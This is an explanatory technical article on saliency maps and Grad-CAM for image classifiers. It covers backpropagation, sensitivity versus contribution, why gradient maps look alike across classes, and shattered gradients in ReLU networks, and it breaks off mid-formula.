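# Grad-CAM and Raw-Gradient Saliency Maps: Locating the Evidence for a Class, and Why Pixel Gradients Are Noisy

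## What an image classifier computes and what its gradient measures

Saliency maps and Grad-CAM are methods of drawing a heatmap over a photograph to show which parts an image classifier responded to. An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives a number to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer" (the dog breed). Both methods start from the gradient, a list of slopes that describes how the number for one class would change if its inputs changed a little. The heatmaps look very different, and explaining why requires a rough understanding of what happens inside the classifier.

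*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its method with a photograph of a cat and a dog. A classifier can give high scores to both "tiger cat" and "boxer" for this photograph, so it makes sense to ask where in the picture the evidence for "tiger cat" is. Finding the cat isn't enough to answer this, because the classifier could be computing the score from the stripes on the cat's fur or from a sofa of the kind that often appears in photographs of cats.

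### From pixels to class scores

The example from here on is VGG-16, a convolutional network that Simonyan and Zisserman trained on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). It has 16 layers with adjustable weights and about 138 million parameters. It is old, but Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on it, and it is simple enough to follow from end to end.

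The input is a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture is 150,528 numbers. The only preparation is to subtract the average colour of the training photographs from every pixel.

Thirteen of the 16 layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer is a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights that slides across the layer's input. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, plus a constant called the bias. The sum becomes one cell in that filter's output grid, which is called a feature map. All filters in VGG-16 are 3 cells wide and 3 high, and extend through every channel of the input. A filter on a colour image therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A filter in the last convolutional layer, whose input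 is 512 feature maps, has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights.

A filter has the same weights at every position, so its feature map shows roughly where one pattern occurs. According to Birchfield, first-layer filters often learn to detect edges and blobs during training. Selvaraju and colleagues, citing earlier studies, expect the last convolutional layers to detect patterns closer to parts of objects.

After each convolution, the network applies a ReLU, the function max(0, z), to every cell, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Without this step, adding layers would not let the network compute anything more than a single linear layer can, because any sequence of linear layers is equivalent to one.

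The network also shrinks its feature maps five times, by max-pooling. This step divides a feature map into squares of 2 by 2 cells and keeps only the largest value in each square, so that both sides of the grid halve. The five poolings split the convolutional layers into five blocks:

| Block | Convolutional layers | Feature maps per layer | Grid (cells) | Receptive field at the end of the block (pixels) | Distance between neighbouring cells (pixels) |
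|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 5 × 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 14 × 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 40 × 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 92 × 92 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 196 × 196 | 16 |

The receptive field of a cell is the patch of the original picture that can affect the cell's value. One 3 by 3 filter covers 3 by 3 pixels. A second covers 5 by 5, because it also takes in the neighbours' patches, and a third covers 7 by 7. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. After one pooling, neighbouring cells lie two pixels apart, so each further filter widens the patch by four pixels instead of two. In the last block, each filter widens it by 32.

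The 14 by 14 cells of the last convolutional layer keep the layout of the photograph, so the cell in the top left corner of the grid corresponds to the top left corner of the picture. But the value of a cell near the middle can depend on a square of 196 by 196 pixels, about three quarters of the picture's area.

After the fifth pooling, 512 grids of 7 by 7 cells remain. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before. The layout of the picture is no longer explicit from here on. The final layer is linear, and for each class c it computes

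y_c = w_c1 h_1 + w_c2 h_2 + … + b_c,

where the h's are the 4,096 outputs of the layer before it, the w's are the weights for class c, and b_c is a bias. The result y_c is the class score, or logit. A last function, the softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of all these powers.

A heatmap of a class's probability would mix evidence for that class with evidence against the others, because the softmax makes each probability depend on every class's score. Suppose there were only three classes, with scores of 3 for "tiger cat", 2 for "boxer" and 0 for something else. The softmax gives "tiger cat" a probability of 71%. If the score for "boxer" drops to 0, the probability of "tiger cat" rises to 91%, although its own score has not changed. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before the softmax.

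### The gradient and how backpropagation computes it

How does the score for "tiger cat" depend on a single number in the picture, say the red value of one pixel on the cat's ear? One could raise that value by a tiny amount, run the network again and divide the change in the score by the change in the pixel. As the change in the pixel shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches the partial derivative ∂y_c/∂x_i, the local slope of the score with respect to that input. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, and for VGG-16 it has 150,528 entries. Together they predict the effect of any small change d to the picture:

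y_c(x + d) ≈ y_c(x) + Σ_i (∂y_c/∂x_i) · d_i.

The formula is reliable only for small changes. It replaces the network with a linear function that fits it at this one picture but may fit poorly further away.

Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single pass from the score back to the pixels, whereas measuring them one at a time would take more than 150,000 runs of the network. It applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. The slope of the score with respect to a layer's input is the slope with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by the layer's own local slope. Johnson (2022), in lecture slides at the University of Michigan, uses the example f = (x + y) · z with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. Going forward, x + y is 3 and f is −12. Going backward, the slope of f with respect to the sum is z, or −4, and the slope of the sum with respect to x is 1. The slope of f with respect to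 x is therefore −4 × 1 = −4, so raising x a little lowers f by four times as much.

In VGG-16 the backward signal (the slopes on their way back) meets three kinds of step.

The local slopes of a convolution are its weights. An input cell's slope is the sum, over all the outputs it helped to compute, of each output's slope times the weight connecting the two. In the last convolutional layer, an input cell away from the edge feeds nine positions in each of 512 feature maps, so its slope is a sum of 4,608 terms, some positive and some negative. Fully connected layers follow the same rule.

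A ReLU has a local slope of one where its input was positive and zero otherwise. Slides from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n compare it to a gate that passes the gradient where the forward input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four cells. The forward inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the gradients arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the 0.4 passes. The 1.1 is the largest of the four, but it is blocked because its cell's forward input was 0.

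Max-pooling sends the whole signal to the cell with the largest value and nothing to the others. In an example from University of Maryland lecture slides, the inputs are 4 and 5 and the arriving signal is 9. The 5 receives all of it and the 4 receives zero, since raising the 4 slightly would not change the maximum. In VGG-16, three of the four cells in every pooling window receive zero.

These rules combine into a single expression. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative as a sum over all paths through the network that lead from an input to the score:

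∂y_c/∂x_i = Σ over paths (product of the weights on the path × product of the local slopes of the nonlinearities on the path).

With ReLUs, each of those local slopes is either one or zero, so a path contributes to the gradient in full or not at all. Max-pooling removes further paths in the same way. The remaining paths depend on the forward pass, so VGG-16's gradient can change from one photograph to another, while a purely linear network would have the same gradient for every photograph.

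### Sensitivity and contribution

The slope at a pixel isn't necessarily evidence for anything. The simplest case in which slope and evidence differ is a linear score with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, y is a person's capital in ten years, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments today, and the weights are w₁ = 1.05 and w₂ = 10. The person puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, so y is $115,000.

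The gradient of y is the pair of weights, 1.05 and 10. By that measure x₂ matters almost ten times as much, and for someone with one more dollar to invest this is the right answer. But if the question is where the 115,000 dollars came from, the ranking flips: x₁ accounts for 105,000 and x₂ for 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the latter, which must be a slip, as its own total requires 10,000.)

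The slope is the score's sensitivity to an input, or how much the score would change if the input changed slightly. The input's share of the total is its contribution, or how much of the current score is due to the input being present rather than absent. For a linear score, sensitivity gives no information about what is present in the input. If x₁ were zero, it would contribute nothing, but the gradient would still be 1.05 and 10.

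Measuring contribution, unlike sensitivity, requires somebody to decide what "absence" means. The figures above compare each investment with zero. If the baseline for x₁ were 95,000 dollars instead, x₁ would contribute only 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 dollars above that baseline, and x₂ would rank first again. The choice is even less obvious for pictures. In VGG-16, a baseline of zero means the average colour, not black, because the average colour is subtracted from each pixel first.

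The most direct way to measure a contribution is to cover part of the photograph with a grey patch, run the network again and see how far the class score falls. Ancona and colleagues note that this is slow, taking up to hours for a single image in one earlier study, and that the result depends heavily on the size of the patch. A faster method is to multiply each input by its slope, which gives exactly the right contributions in the investment example. In a deep network, the products need not add up to the score. They do for linear functions, and the results of Ancona and colleagues imply that they also do for ReLU networks without biases, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is slightly too strict in limiting this to linear functions. VGG-16 has biases, so the exception does not cover it.

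A raw-gradient saliency map shows how sensitive the cat score is to each pixel, but finding the evidence for the cat requires knowing how much each pixel contributed to that score. Sensitivity is still the right thing to measure for some problems. Weather forecasters trace how strongly a forecast depends on each of its initial conditions, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the gradient of a neural network as the counterpart of that calculation. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial images as another use, since disrupting a classifier's output with the smallest possible change to the picture requires knowing which small changes move the score most. For explaining a prediction, though, they think the effect of a feature's presence is usually what matters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also questions judging a pixel's importance by infinitesimal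 changes.

Papers in this literature use the same terms differently. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, makes the same distinction but reserves the word "saliency" for what this report calls contribution. By that definition, a saliency map made from plain gradients does not show saliency. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses "saliency" for the whole family of methods, and "attribution" for those that split the output into contributions from the inputs. Ancona and colleagues distinguish "local" from "global" attribution, where "global" still refers to a single image.

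A raw-gradient saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its slope. On the photograph of the cat and the dog, this map is finely speckled, with bright and dark dots side by side and often no clear outline of either animal. Grad-CAM merges the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into one 14 by 14 grid and stretches it over the picture. The resulting map is a coarse, soft patch of colour that roughly covers the cat or the dog.

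## How a raw-gradient saliency map is made and why different classes give similar maps

The speckled raw-gradient map is older than Grad-CAM. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), a year before VGG-16, using a smaller network with five convolutional layers. Birchfield still teaches it in 2026, then moves on to Grad-CAM because raw maps tend to be noisy.

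### The recipe

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a classifier whose score is linear, y_c = w · x + b, so each pixel value has one fixed weight. They argue that the size of this weight defines how important the pixel is for the class. A deep network's score is not linear, so near a given photograph they replace it with its first-order Taylor expansion, the local linear approximation described earlier. The weights in this approximation are the entries of the gradient.

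As in the investment example, such weights measure sensitivity, not contribution. Simonyan and colleagues also give a more careful reading, in which a pixel with a large slope needs to change only a little to affect the score a lot. They expect such pixels to lie on the object but don't derive this.

The map itself takes four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and choose a class c.
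2. Run one backward pass from the score y_c to the pixels. This gives three slopes per pixel, one for each colour.
3. Drop the sign of every slope.
4. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three colour values. A pixel with slopes of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets a brightness of 0.7.

For VGG-16, the map is a grid of 224 by 224 brightness values. Simonyan and colleagues made each of their published maps by computing one map for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, then averaging the ten.

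In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest a reason to drop the signs. A dark ball on a bright background would have negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the large collection of photographs on which most of these networks train. They think the sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also cap the brightest pixels at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme slopes can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

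Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the localization task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a program had to name the object in a picture and draw a box around it. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The comparison somewhat favours the winner, because Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on image labels, without any boxes. To turn a map into a box, they used GraphCut, an algorithm that divides a picture into foreground and background by colour. They sampled the object's colours where the map was brightest (the top 5% of pixels) and the background's where it was dimmest (the bottom 30%), then drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They added this step because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The 46.4% error therefore reflects both the map and the colour segmentation.

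They describe the map as specific to a class. But their pictures show only the map for each photograph's highest-scoring class, so readers can't tell whether the map for another class would look different.

### One set of features for every class

The chain rule gives a reason to expect some resemblance. Split the network in two at some layer, and call the outputs of that layer features, F₁ to F_K. The first half computes the features from the pixels and the second half computes the class scores from the features. The slope of a class score at pixel value i is then

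∂y_c/∂x_i = Σ_k (∂F_k/∂x_i) · (∂y_c/∂F_k),

or, for all pixels at once, ∇y_c = Jᵀ g_c. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the slope of every feature with respect to every pixel value. The list g_c holds the slope of the class score with respect to every feature. J depends on the photograph, but it doesn't depend on the class. Only g_c does.

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), split the network just before the final linear layer, the only part that the classes don't share. In VGG-16 this leaves 4,096 features, and g_c, the gradient of class c's score with respect to those features, is the row of 4,096 weights for class c. The pixel gradients for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are therefore weighted sums of the same 4,096 pixel maps, one per feature.

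Different classes often give similar maps because the map drops the sign of the gradient. A feature that counts against a class has a negative weight, but without the sign it lights up just as a feature in favour would. Sharing features would not by itself make the maps similar, since two classes could put their weight on entirely different features.

A network small enough to work out by hand makes this visible. Its photograph has four pixels in two patches, (1, 0 | 0, 1). Let the left patch be the cat and the right patch the dog. Within a patch, call the first pixel a and the second b. The network has two channels:

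- Channel 1 computes ReLU(2a − b), which is 2 on the left patch and 0 on the right.
- Channel 2 computes ReLU(−a + 2b), which is 0 on the left patch and 2 on the right.

Averaging each channel over the two patches gives the features F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 1. The class scores are

cat = F₁ − 0.8 F₂ and dog = −0.8 F₁ + F₂,

so both are 0.2. Raising the first pixel by a small amount raises channel 1 by twice that amount on one of two patches, so the slope of F₁ there is 2/2 = 1. The other slopes follow in the same way:

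| | Left a | Left b | Right a | Right b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope of F₁ | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of F₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient of cat score | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Gradient of dog score | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat map without signs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dog map without signs | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two gradients, signs included, are almost exact opposites. Their cosine similarity is −0.98, on a scale from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Taking absolute values removes the signs and changes the similarity to +0.98. The cat map puts 44% of its total brightness on the dog, all of it from a feature that lowers the cat score.

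Keeping the signs of the gradient distinguishes the two classes but doesn't show where the cat is. The sign at a pixel only indicates whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score, and in the cat gradient each patch has one positive and one negative slope. Multiplying each slope by its pixel value gives the pixels' contributions to the cat score, which are 1, 0, 0 and −0.8, so the left patch counts for the cat and the right patch against it. The contributions add up to the cat score of 0.2 (this network has no biases).

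With thousands of features instead of two, maps could resemble each other even if the classes were unrelated. Suppose the weights of every class were independent random numbers with mean zero and variance v. The expected square of the slope at pixel i would then be v · Σ_k (∂F_k/∂x_i)², which is the same for every class. Pixels to which the features respond strongly as a group would tend to be bright in every map, so two maps would share a rough outline but differ in their individual dots. The weights of a trained network aren't random, so this calculation shows only that maps can share an outline even when the classes share no evidence.

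### Gradients of scores and gradients of probabilities

Could the gradient of the class's probability do better than the gradient of its score? Raising y_c by a little raises the class's probability p_c at the rate p_c(1 − p_c), and raising another score y_s lowers p_c at the rate p_c p_s. The chain rule then gives

∇p_c = p_c · (∇y_c − Σ_s p_s ∇y_s).

The gradient of the softmax probability p_c is p_c times the difference between class c's score gradient and the probability-weighted average of all the score gradients. Subtracting the average removes what the classes have in common and leaves what favours class c over the others.

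In the small network, both probabilities are 0.5. The softmax gradient is (0.45, −0.225, 0.225, −0.45) for the cat and the negative of that for the dog, so the two maps are identical once the signs are dropped. This holds for any classifier with two classes, because the probabilities add up to one and anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a paper on applying saliency methods to time series, also notes that the signed maps for two classes are nearly inverted. With 1,000 classes, the unsigned maps for two classes can differ, but they are close when those two classes hold nearly all the probability.

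So softmax gradients can make the class problem worse in a map without signs, but they have a clear use when the signs are kept. Wang and Wang prove that the softmax gradient is proportional to a "weighted contrast", which is the gradient of the target score minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients, with more weight on likely rivals. They also compared the two gradients on nine networks and ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, changing every pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign. Following the softmax gradient increased the target class's probability and the network's accuracy. Following the score gradient increased the target score but didn't reliably increase probability or accuracy, because the same change can raise the rivals' scores too.

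In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. They also corrected an equation and learned from Wang and Wang that the largest change to a pixel had been 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than the published 0.001.

The formula can also be turned around:

∇y_c = Σ_s p_s ∇y_s + ∇p_c / p_c.

The sum on the right is the same for every class, so each class's score gradient is a shared part plus a part specific to that class. In the small network the shared part is tiny, at most 0.1 at any pixel, and the maps look similar because they drop the gradients' signs. In another network the shared part could be large, and the gradients would then be similar even with their signs kept.

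A classifier's predictions don't limit the size of the gradient component that all classes share. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But it changes every score's gradient by the gradient of the added function. Wang and Wang give the linear case, in which the weight of one feature rises by the same amount for all classes.

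If we add five times the second pixel's value to both of the small network's scores, the cat gradient becomes (1, 4.5, 0.4, −0.8) and the dog gradient becomes (−0.8, 5.4, −0.5, 1). Both maps are now brightest at the second pixel, whose value in this photograph is zero, and the cosine similarity of the signed gradients is 0.86. The added term cancels in the softmax, so the network still classifies every possible picture as before and the softmax gradients are unchanged.

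That proof is about networks someone could build, and Srinivas and Fleuret are puzzled that the gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly. They hypothesize that training also turns the scores into a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, so that the gradient partly describes the pictures and not only the decision between classes. In experiments with an 18-layer network on small photographs from 100 classes, the gradients became more structured when extra training terms improved this implicit model, and less structured when it got worse. These results support the hypothesis, but Srinivas and Fleuret call its extension to ordinary training a conjecture. They don't measure how much of a typical gradient is common to all classes.

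### How similar the maps of trained networks are

The common claim that raw-gradient maps hardly change with the class usually comes from Selvaraju and colleagues, who write that pixel-gradient methods in general produce "nearly identical" visualizations for different classes. They include the maps of Simonyan and colleagues in this group. But the two pictures Selvaraju and colleagues cite, one for "tiger cat" and one for "boxer", both come from guided backpropagation, a variant that blocks additional signals on the way back through each ReLU.

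Guided backpropagation has a problem that the plain gradient doesn't share. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that many modified forms of backpropagation are insensitive to class because the backward signal converges to much the same result whatever class it started from. According to the paper, this can happen only with modified backpropagation rules. The pictures in the Grad-CAM paper are therefore weak evidence about the plain gradient, whose maps for different classes can be similar for the reasons above but don't have to be.

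In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) report that Mahendran and Vedaldi had found in 2016 that the maps for different classes could not be told apart by eye, for either the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for photographs with two recognizable objects. They made a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and coloured the result red where the first class dominated and blue where the second did. Identical maps would give a plain grey picture. Guided backpropagation separated the two objects least, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, seemed to separate them best. Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad themselves and judged the results by eye on a handful of pictures, and they say that they cannot explain the differences.

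SmoothGrad did less well in a similar comparison in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021). In a photograph of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat, the smoothed gradient for the cat also highlights the dog. Based on the small network, we would expect this if features of the dog lower the cat's score, but the picture alone can't establish that this is the cause.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a test of this resemblance that compares the maps for a network's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, for instance by their correlation. Rebuffi and colleagues ran the test with VGG-16 on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class. Guided backpropagation gave correlations close to 1. Summing the signed gradients over channels gave negative correlations, as in the cat-and-dog network. They think this reflects opposing relationships that the network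 has learned between likely and unlikely classes. The negative result doesn't apply to the 2013 recipe, which drops the signs. As the small network shows, dropping them can turn a strong negative similarity into an equally strong positive one.

Wang and Wang avoided visual comparisons of pixel maps in their main results. They write that the photograph's outlines and textures dominate such maps, so even switching from scores to probabilities makes almost no visible difference. For visual comparisons, they used coarser methods that stop at the last convolutional layer, including Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, on networks trained to recognize 200 bird species and other fine-grained categories. The score-based maps for the two most likely classes were very similar.

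Wang and Wang also measured the effect of this resemblance, using bird photographs where the second-ranked species had a probability above 10%. On average, that species had 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that the Grad-CAM map marked as favourable to the second species. Its share should have risen sharply if those regions distinguished it from the top-ranked species. The share rose to 41% with score-based maps and 78% with softmax-based maps. Eriksson and colleagues got 46% and 76%. Both teams thus found that score-based maps mostly mark evidence common to the two species.

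The most recent measurements of overlap likewise concern Grad-CAM and its relatives. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) took the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's first and second guesses and counted how many pixels were in both sets. Two random sets of this size would share about 5% of their pixels. The test was much more lenient, requiring only that the typical overlap be below 50%. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with DenseNet but not with VGG, ResNet or ConvNeXt. So shared features can produce similar maps even when the maps are computed in layers well above the pixels.

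Such overlap isn't always a fault, though. When a photograph shows a single bird, the network's second guess is likely to be another kind of bird, and the evidence for both guesses may be on the same animal. A photograph with a cat and a dog is a fairer test, because the evidence for each class should be in a different place. Even then, *Don't Get Me Wrong* points out that similar maps may mean the classifier never learned the right features for the two classes, in which case faithful maps would have to look the same.

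## Why the gradient changes sharply between nearly identical images

A raw-gradient map describes how a network responds at one exact image. An imperceptible change to the image usually barely moves the class score, but it can change the gradient, and therefore the map, a lot. This happens because ReLUs make the score a piecewise linear function of the pixels, and the gradient can jump from one linear piece to the next.

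### One linear function for each pattern of active units

For a given photograph, each ReLU is either active, with a positive input, or inactive. Once we know which units are active, only weighted sums and constants remain, so the score is a linear function of the pixels. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) uses the term "activation region" for a set of inputs that share one pattern of active units. The gradient is the same everywhere within a region. At the border to the next region a unit switches on or off, and the gradient jumps. (VGG-16 has further borders where a different cell becomes the largest in a max-pooling window.)

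A function of one variable with three ReLUs is enough to show this. Let A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − 1) and C = ReLU(x − 2), and let the score be

y = A − 2B + 2C.

| Range of x | Active units | Score y | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | A | x | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | A, B | 2 − x | −1 |
| above 2 | A, B, C | x − 2 | 1 |

The score is 0.99 at both x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, but the slope changes from 1 to −1 because unit B switches on in between. B lowers the slope by 2 as soon as it switches on, but it lowers the score by only 0.02 at x = 1.01, where its output is 0.01.

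Units in a deep network behave in the same way. A unit near its threshold contributes almost nothing to the score, but the paths through it count towards the gradient only when it is on. If unit u has input z_u and output h_u, the gradient changes by (∂y_c/∂h_u) · ∇z_u when u switches on. VGG-16 computes about 13.6 million ReLU outputs for each photograph, so even a faint change to the picture can switch some of them. Local derivatives can't be used to predict these changes because, as Torop, Masoomi and colleagues point out, the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

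The gradient jumps more often where the borders between linear regions are closer together. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) links the jumps to the number of regions, the maximum of which can grow exponentially with depth. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* proves an upper bound on the average number of regions in a network with random weights, and its experiments found that the number stays far below the maximum throughout training. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to how often the gradient jumps near a real photograph.

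### Shattered gradients in untrained networks

To see how depth affects the jumps, Balduzzi and colleagues built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and random weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like brown noise, a random walk in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step. Every input weight in this network is 1, so a unit switches on when x passes its random threshold, and then adds its random output weight to the derivative. Neighbouring grid points share nearly all their active units, so their derivatives are close. In the limit of infinitely many units, the derivative becomes Brownian motion.

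With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before, even though consecutive inputs were only about 0.016 apart. Balduzzi and colleagues call this loss of structure with depth the shattering of gradients.

The proof counts the active paths, whose weight products add up to the derivative. In an untrained network, the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, so the products of the weights along two different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs can therefore be correlated only through co-active paths, which are active for both inputs.

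Suppose the network has L layers of N units, and the weights have variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. Suppose also that half of the units in each layer are active for each input, and a quarter are active for both. The count is then:

- (N/2)^L paths are active for a given input.
- (N/4)^L paths are co-active.
- The product of the weights on each path has variance (2/N)^L.

The variance of the gradient is (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1, and the covariance between the two gradients is (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L. Since the variance is 1, this is also their correlation. Each layer halves the correlation, so after 10 layers it is about 0.001.

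Residual networks lose the correlation more slowly because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so a path can either pass through a layer or go around it. Going around contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance, while passing through contributes 1 to the variance and 1/2 to the covariance. Over L layers, the variance is 2^L and the covariance is (3/2)^L, so the correlation is (3/4)^L.

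Batch normalization, which rescales the inputs of each unit to a standard mean and spread over a batch of examples, makes a much bigger difference in a residual network. The signal on the skip connections grows from layer to layer, while the part that each new layer adds stays the same size. The layer at depth l adds only about 1/l as much variance as the signal already has, so deeper layers disturb the gradient less. The correlation now falls roughly as 1/√L. Some networks also multiply the output of each layer by a factor β below 1 before adding it, which slows the fall to about 1/(β√L).

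| Untrained network | Correlation for large L | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Residual, no batch normalization | (3/4)^L | 0.06 | practically 0 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | about 1/√L | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.96 | 0.7 |

The formula 1/(β√L) describes only the trend at great depth. For β = 0.1 and L = 100, it would give a correlation of 1. The published value of 0.7 and the 10-layer values in the last two rows come from the exact product in the proof.

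Balduzzi and colleagues also compared convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They looked at which images in batches of 256 had similar gradients. In plain networks the pattern of similarity quickly disappeared with depth, but in residual networks it was still visible at 50 layers.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" studies training rather than heatmaps. Training averages the gradients of many examples, and if those gradients are unrelated, the average has no clear direction. To test this, the paper uses a network without skip connections, initialized so that its ReLUs cancel out. The network starts as a linear function, so its gradient is initially the same for every input. With nearly 200 layers, it performed about as well as a residual network.

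### What the theorems leave open

Later papers often treat shattering as the reason raw-gradient maps look noisy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, credits SmoothGrad with addressing the "shattered gradient problem". Hill, McKee and colleagues write in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (2025) that SmoothGrad was conceived for that purpose, although its inventors, Smilkov and colleagues, don't mention shattering.

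The theorems support much less than this. They apply to fully connected networks at initialization, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They also concern the correlation between gradients at two different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels within one map. The graininess of a single map has separate causes.

The theorems assume that only half of the units active for one input are active for the other, as independent coin flips would give, so they don't cover two nearly identical images. If a share q of the active units in each layer stays active instead, the correlation between the two gradients in a plain network with L layers is q^L rather than 1/2^L. With q = 0.99, it is 0.90 after 10 layers and 0.37 after 100. So a very small change to an image can leave most of the gradient intact even in a deep untrained network, if it switches few enough units.

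*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves something similar for random convolutional networks. With high probability, their gradient doesn't change much within a small ball around an input. This is compatible with the white noise in the 24-layer network, since the grid points may have been too far apart to fall within such a ball.

The coin-flip assumption best fits networks with batch normalization. In networks without batch normalization, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth. VGG-16 predates batch normalization, so we expect the correlation between its gradients for the two inputs to fall more slowly than 1/2^L, even before training.

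### Evidence from trained networks

Several later results fit the expectation that training makes gradients less erratic. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the maps became worse at predicting how the output responds to changes in the input. One explanation it offers is that random weights make the function less smooth. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested whether poor gradient maps are left over from the random initialization, using artificial images that combine a block containing a digit with a block containing no information. It concluded that initialization plays little role after training. In theoretical work, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) suggests that training may implicitly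 reduce how densely the linear regions are packed, but leaves open how this happens.

None of these works repeats Balduzzi and colleagues' measurement before and after training, so it is still unclear how much shattering a trained network retains. There is better evidence that a trained network's gradient can change sharply.

Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivative at a single pixel as they added noise to a photograph. They generated one image of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and added it in small steps, from none to all of it. At each step they computed the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values, and divided them by the largest derivative anywhere in the image so that fluctuations in negligible derivatives wouldn't look important.

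All three slopes changed considerably between the first image and the last, although the two looked the same and the network classified every image in between correctly. Smilkov and colleagues used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, for their experiments on photographs, but they don't name the network for this plot. They changed the image in a random direction, so they didn't need to search for one that made the slopes vary. But they show only one pixel in one photograph, and they don't count how many units switched.

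*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) searched for the small change to a photograph that would alter its saliency map the most. The trained network, a ResNet, gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original photograph and 0.7307 for the changed one. The two pictures look almost identical, but their maps are very different. This shows that such changes exist near a real photograph, not that a typical small change has this effect.

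How sharply the gradient changes also depends on how people train the network. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) added random noise to small photographs and measured the change in the gradient relative to its original size:

‖∇f(x + ε) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖.

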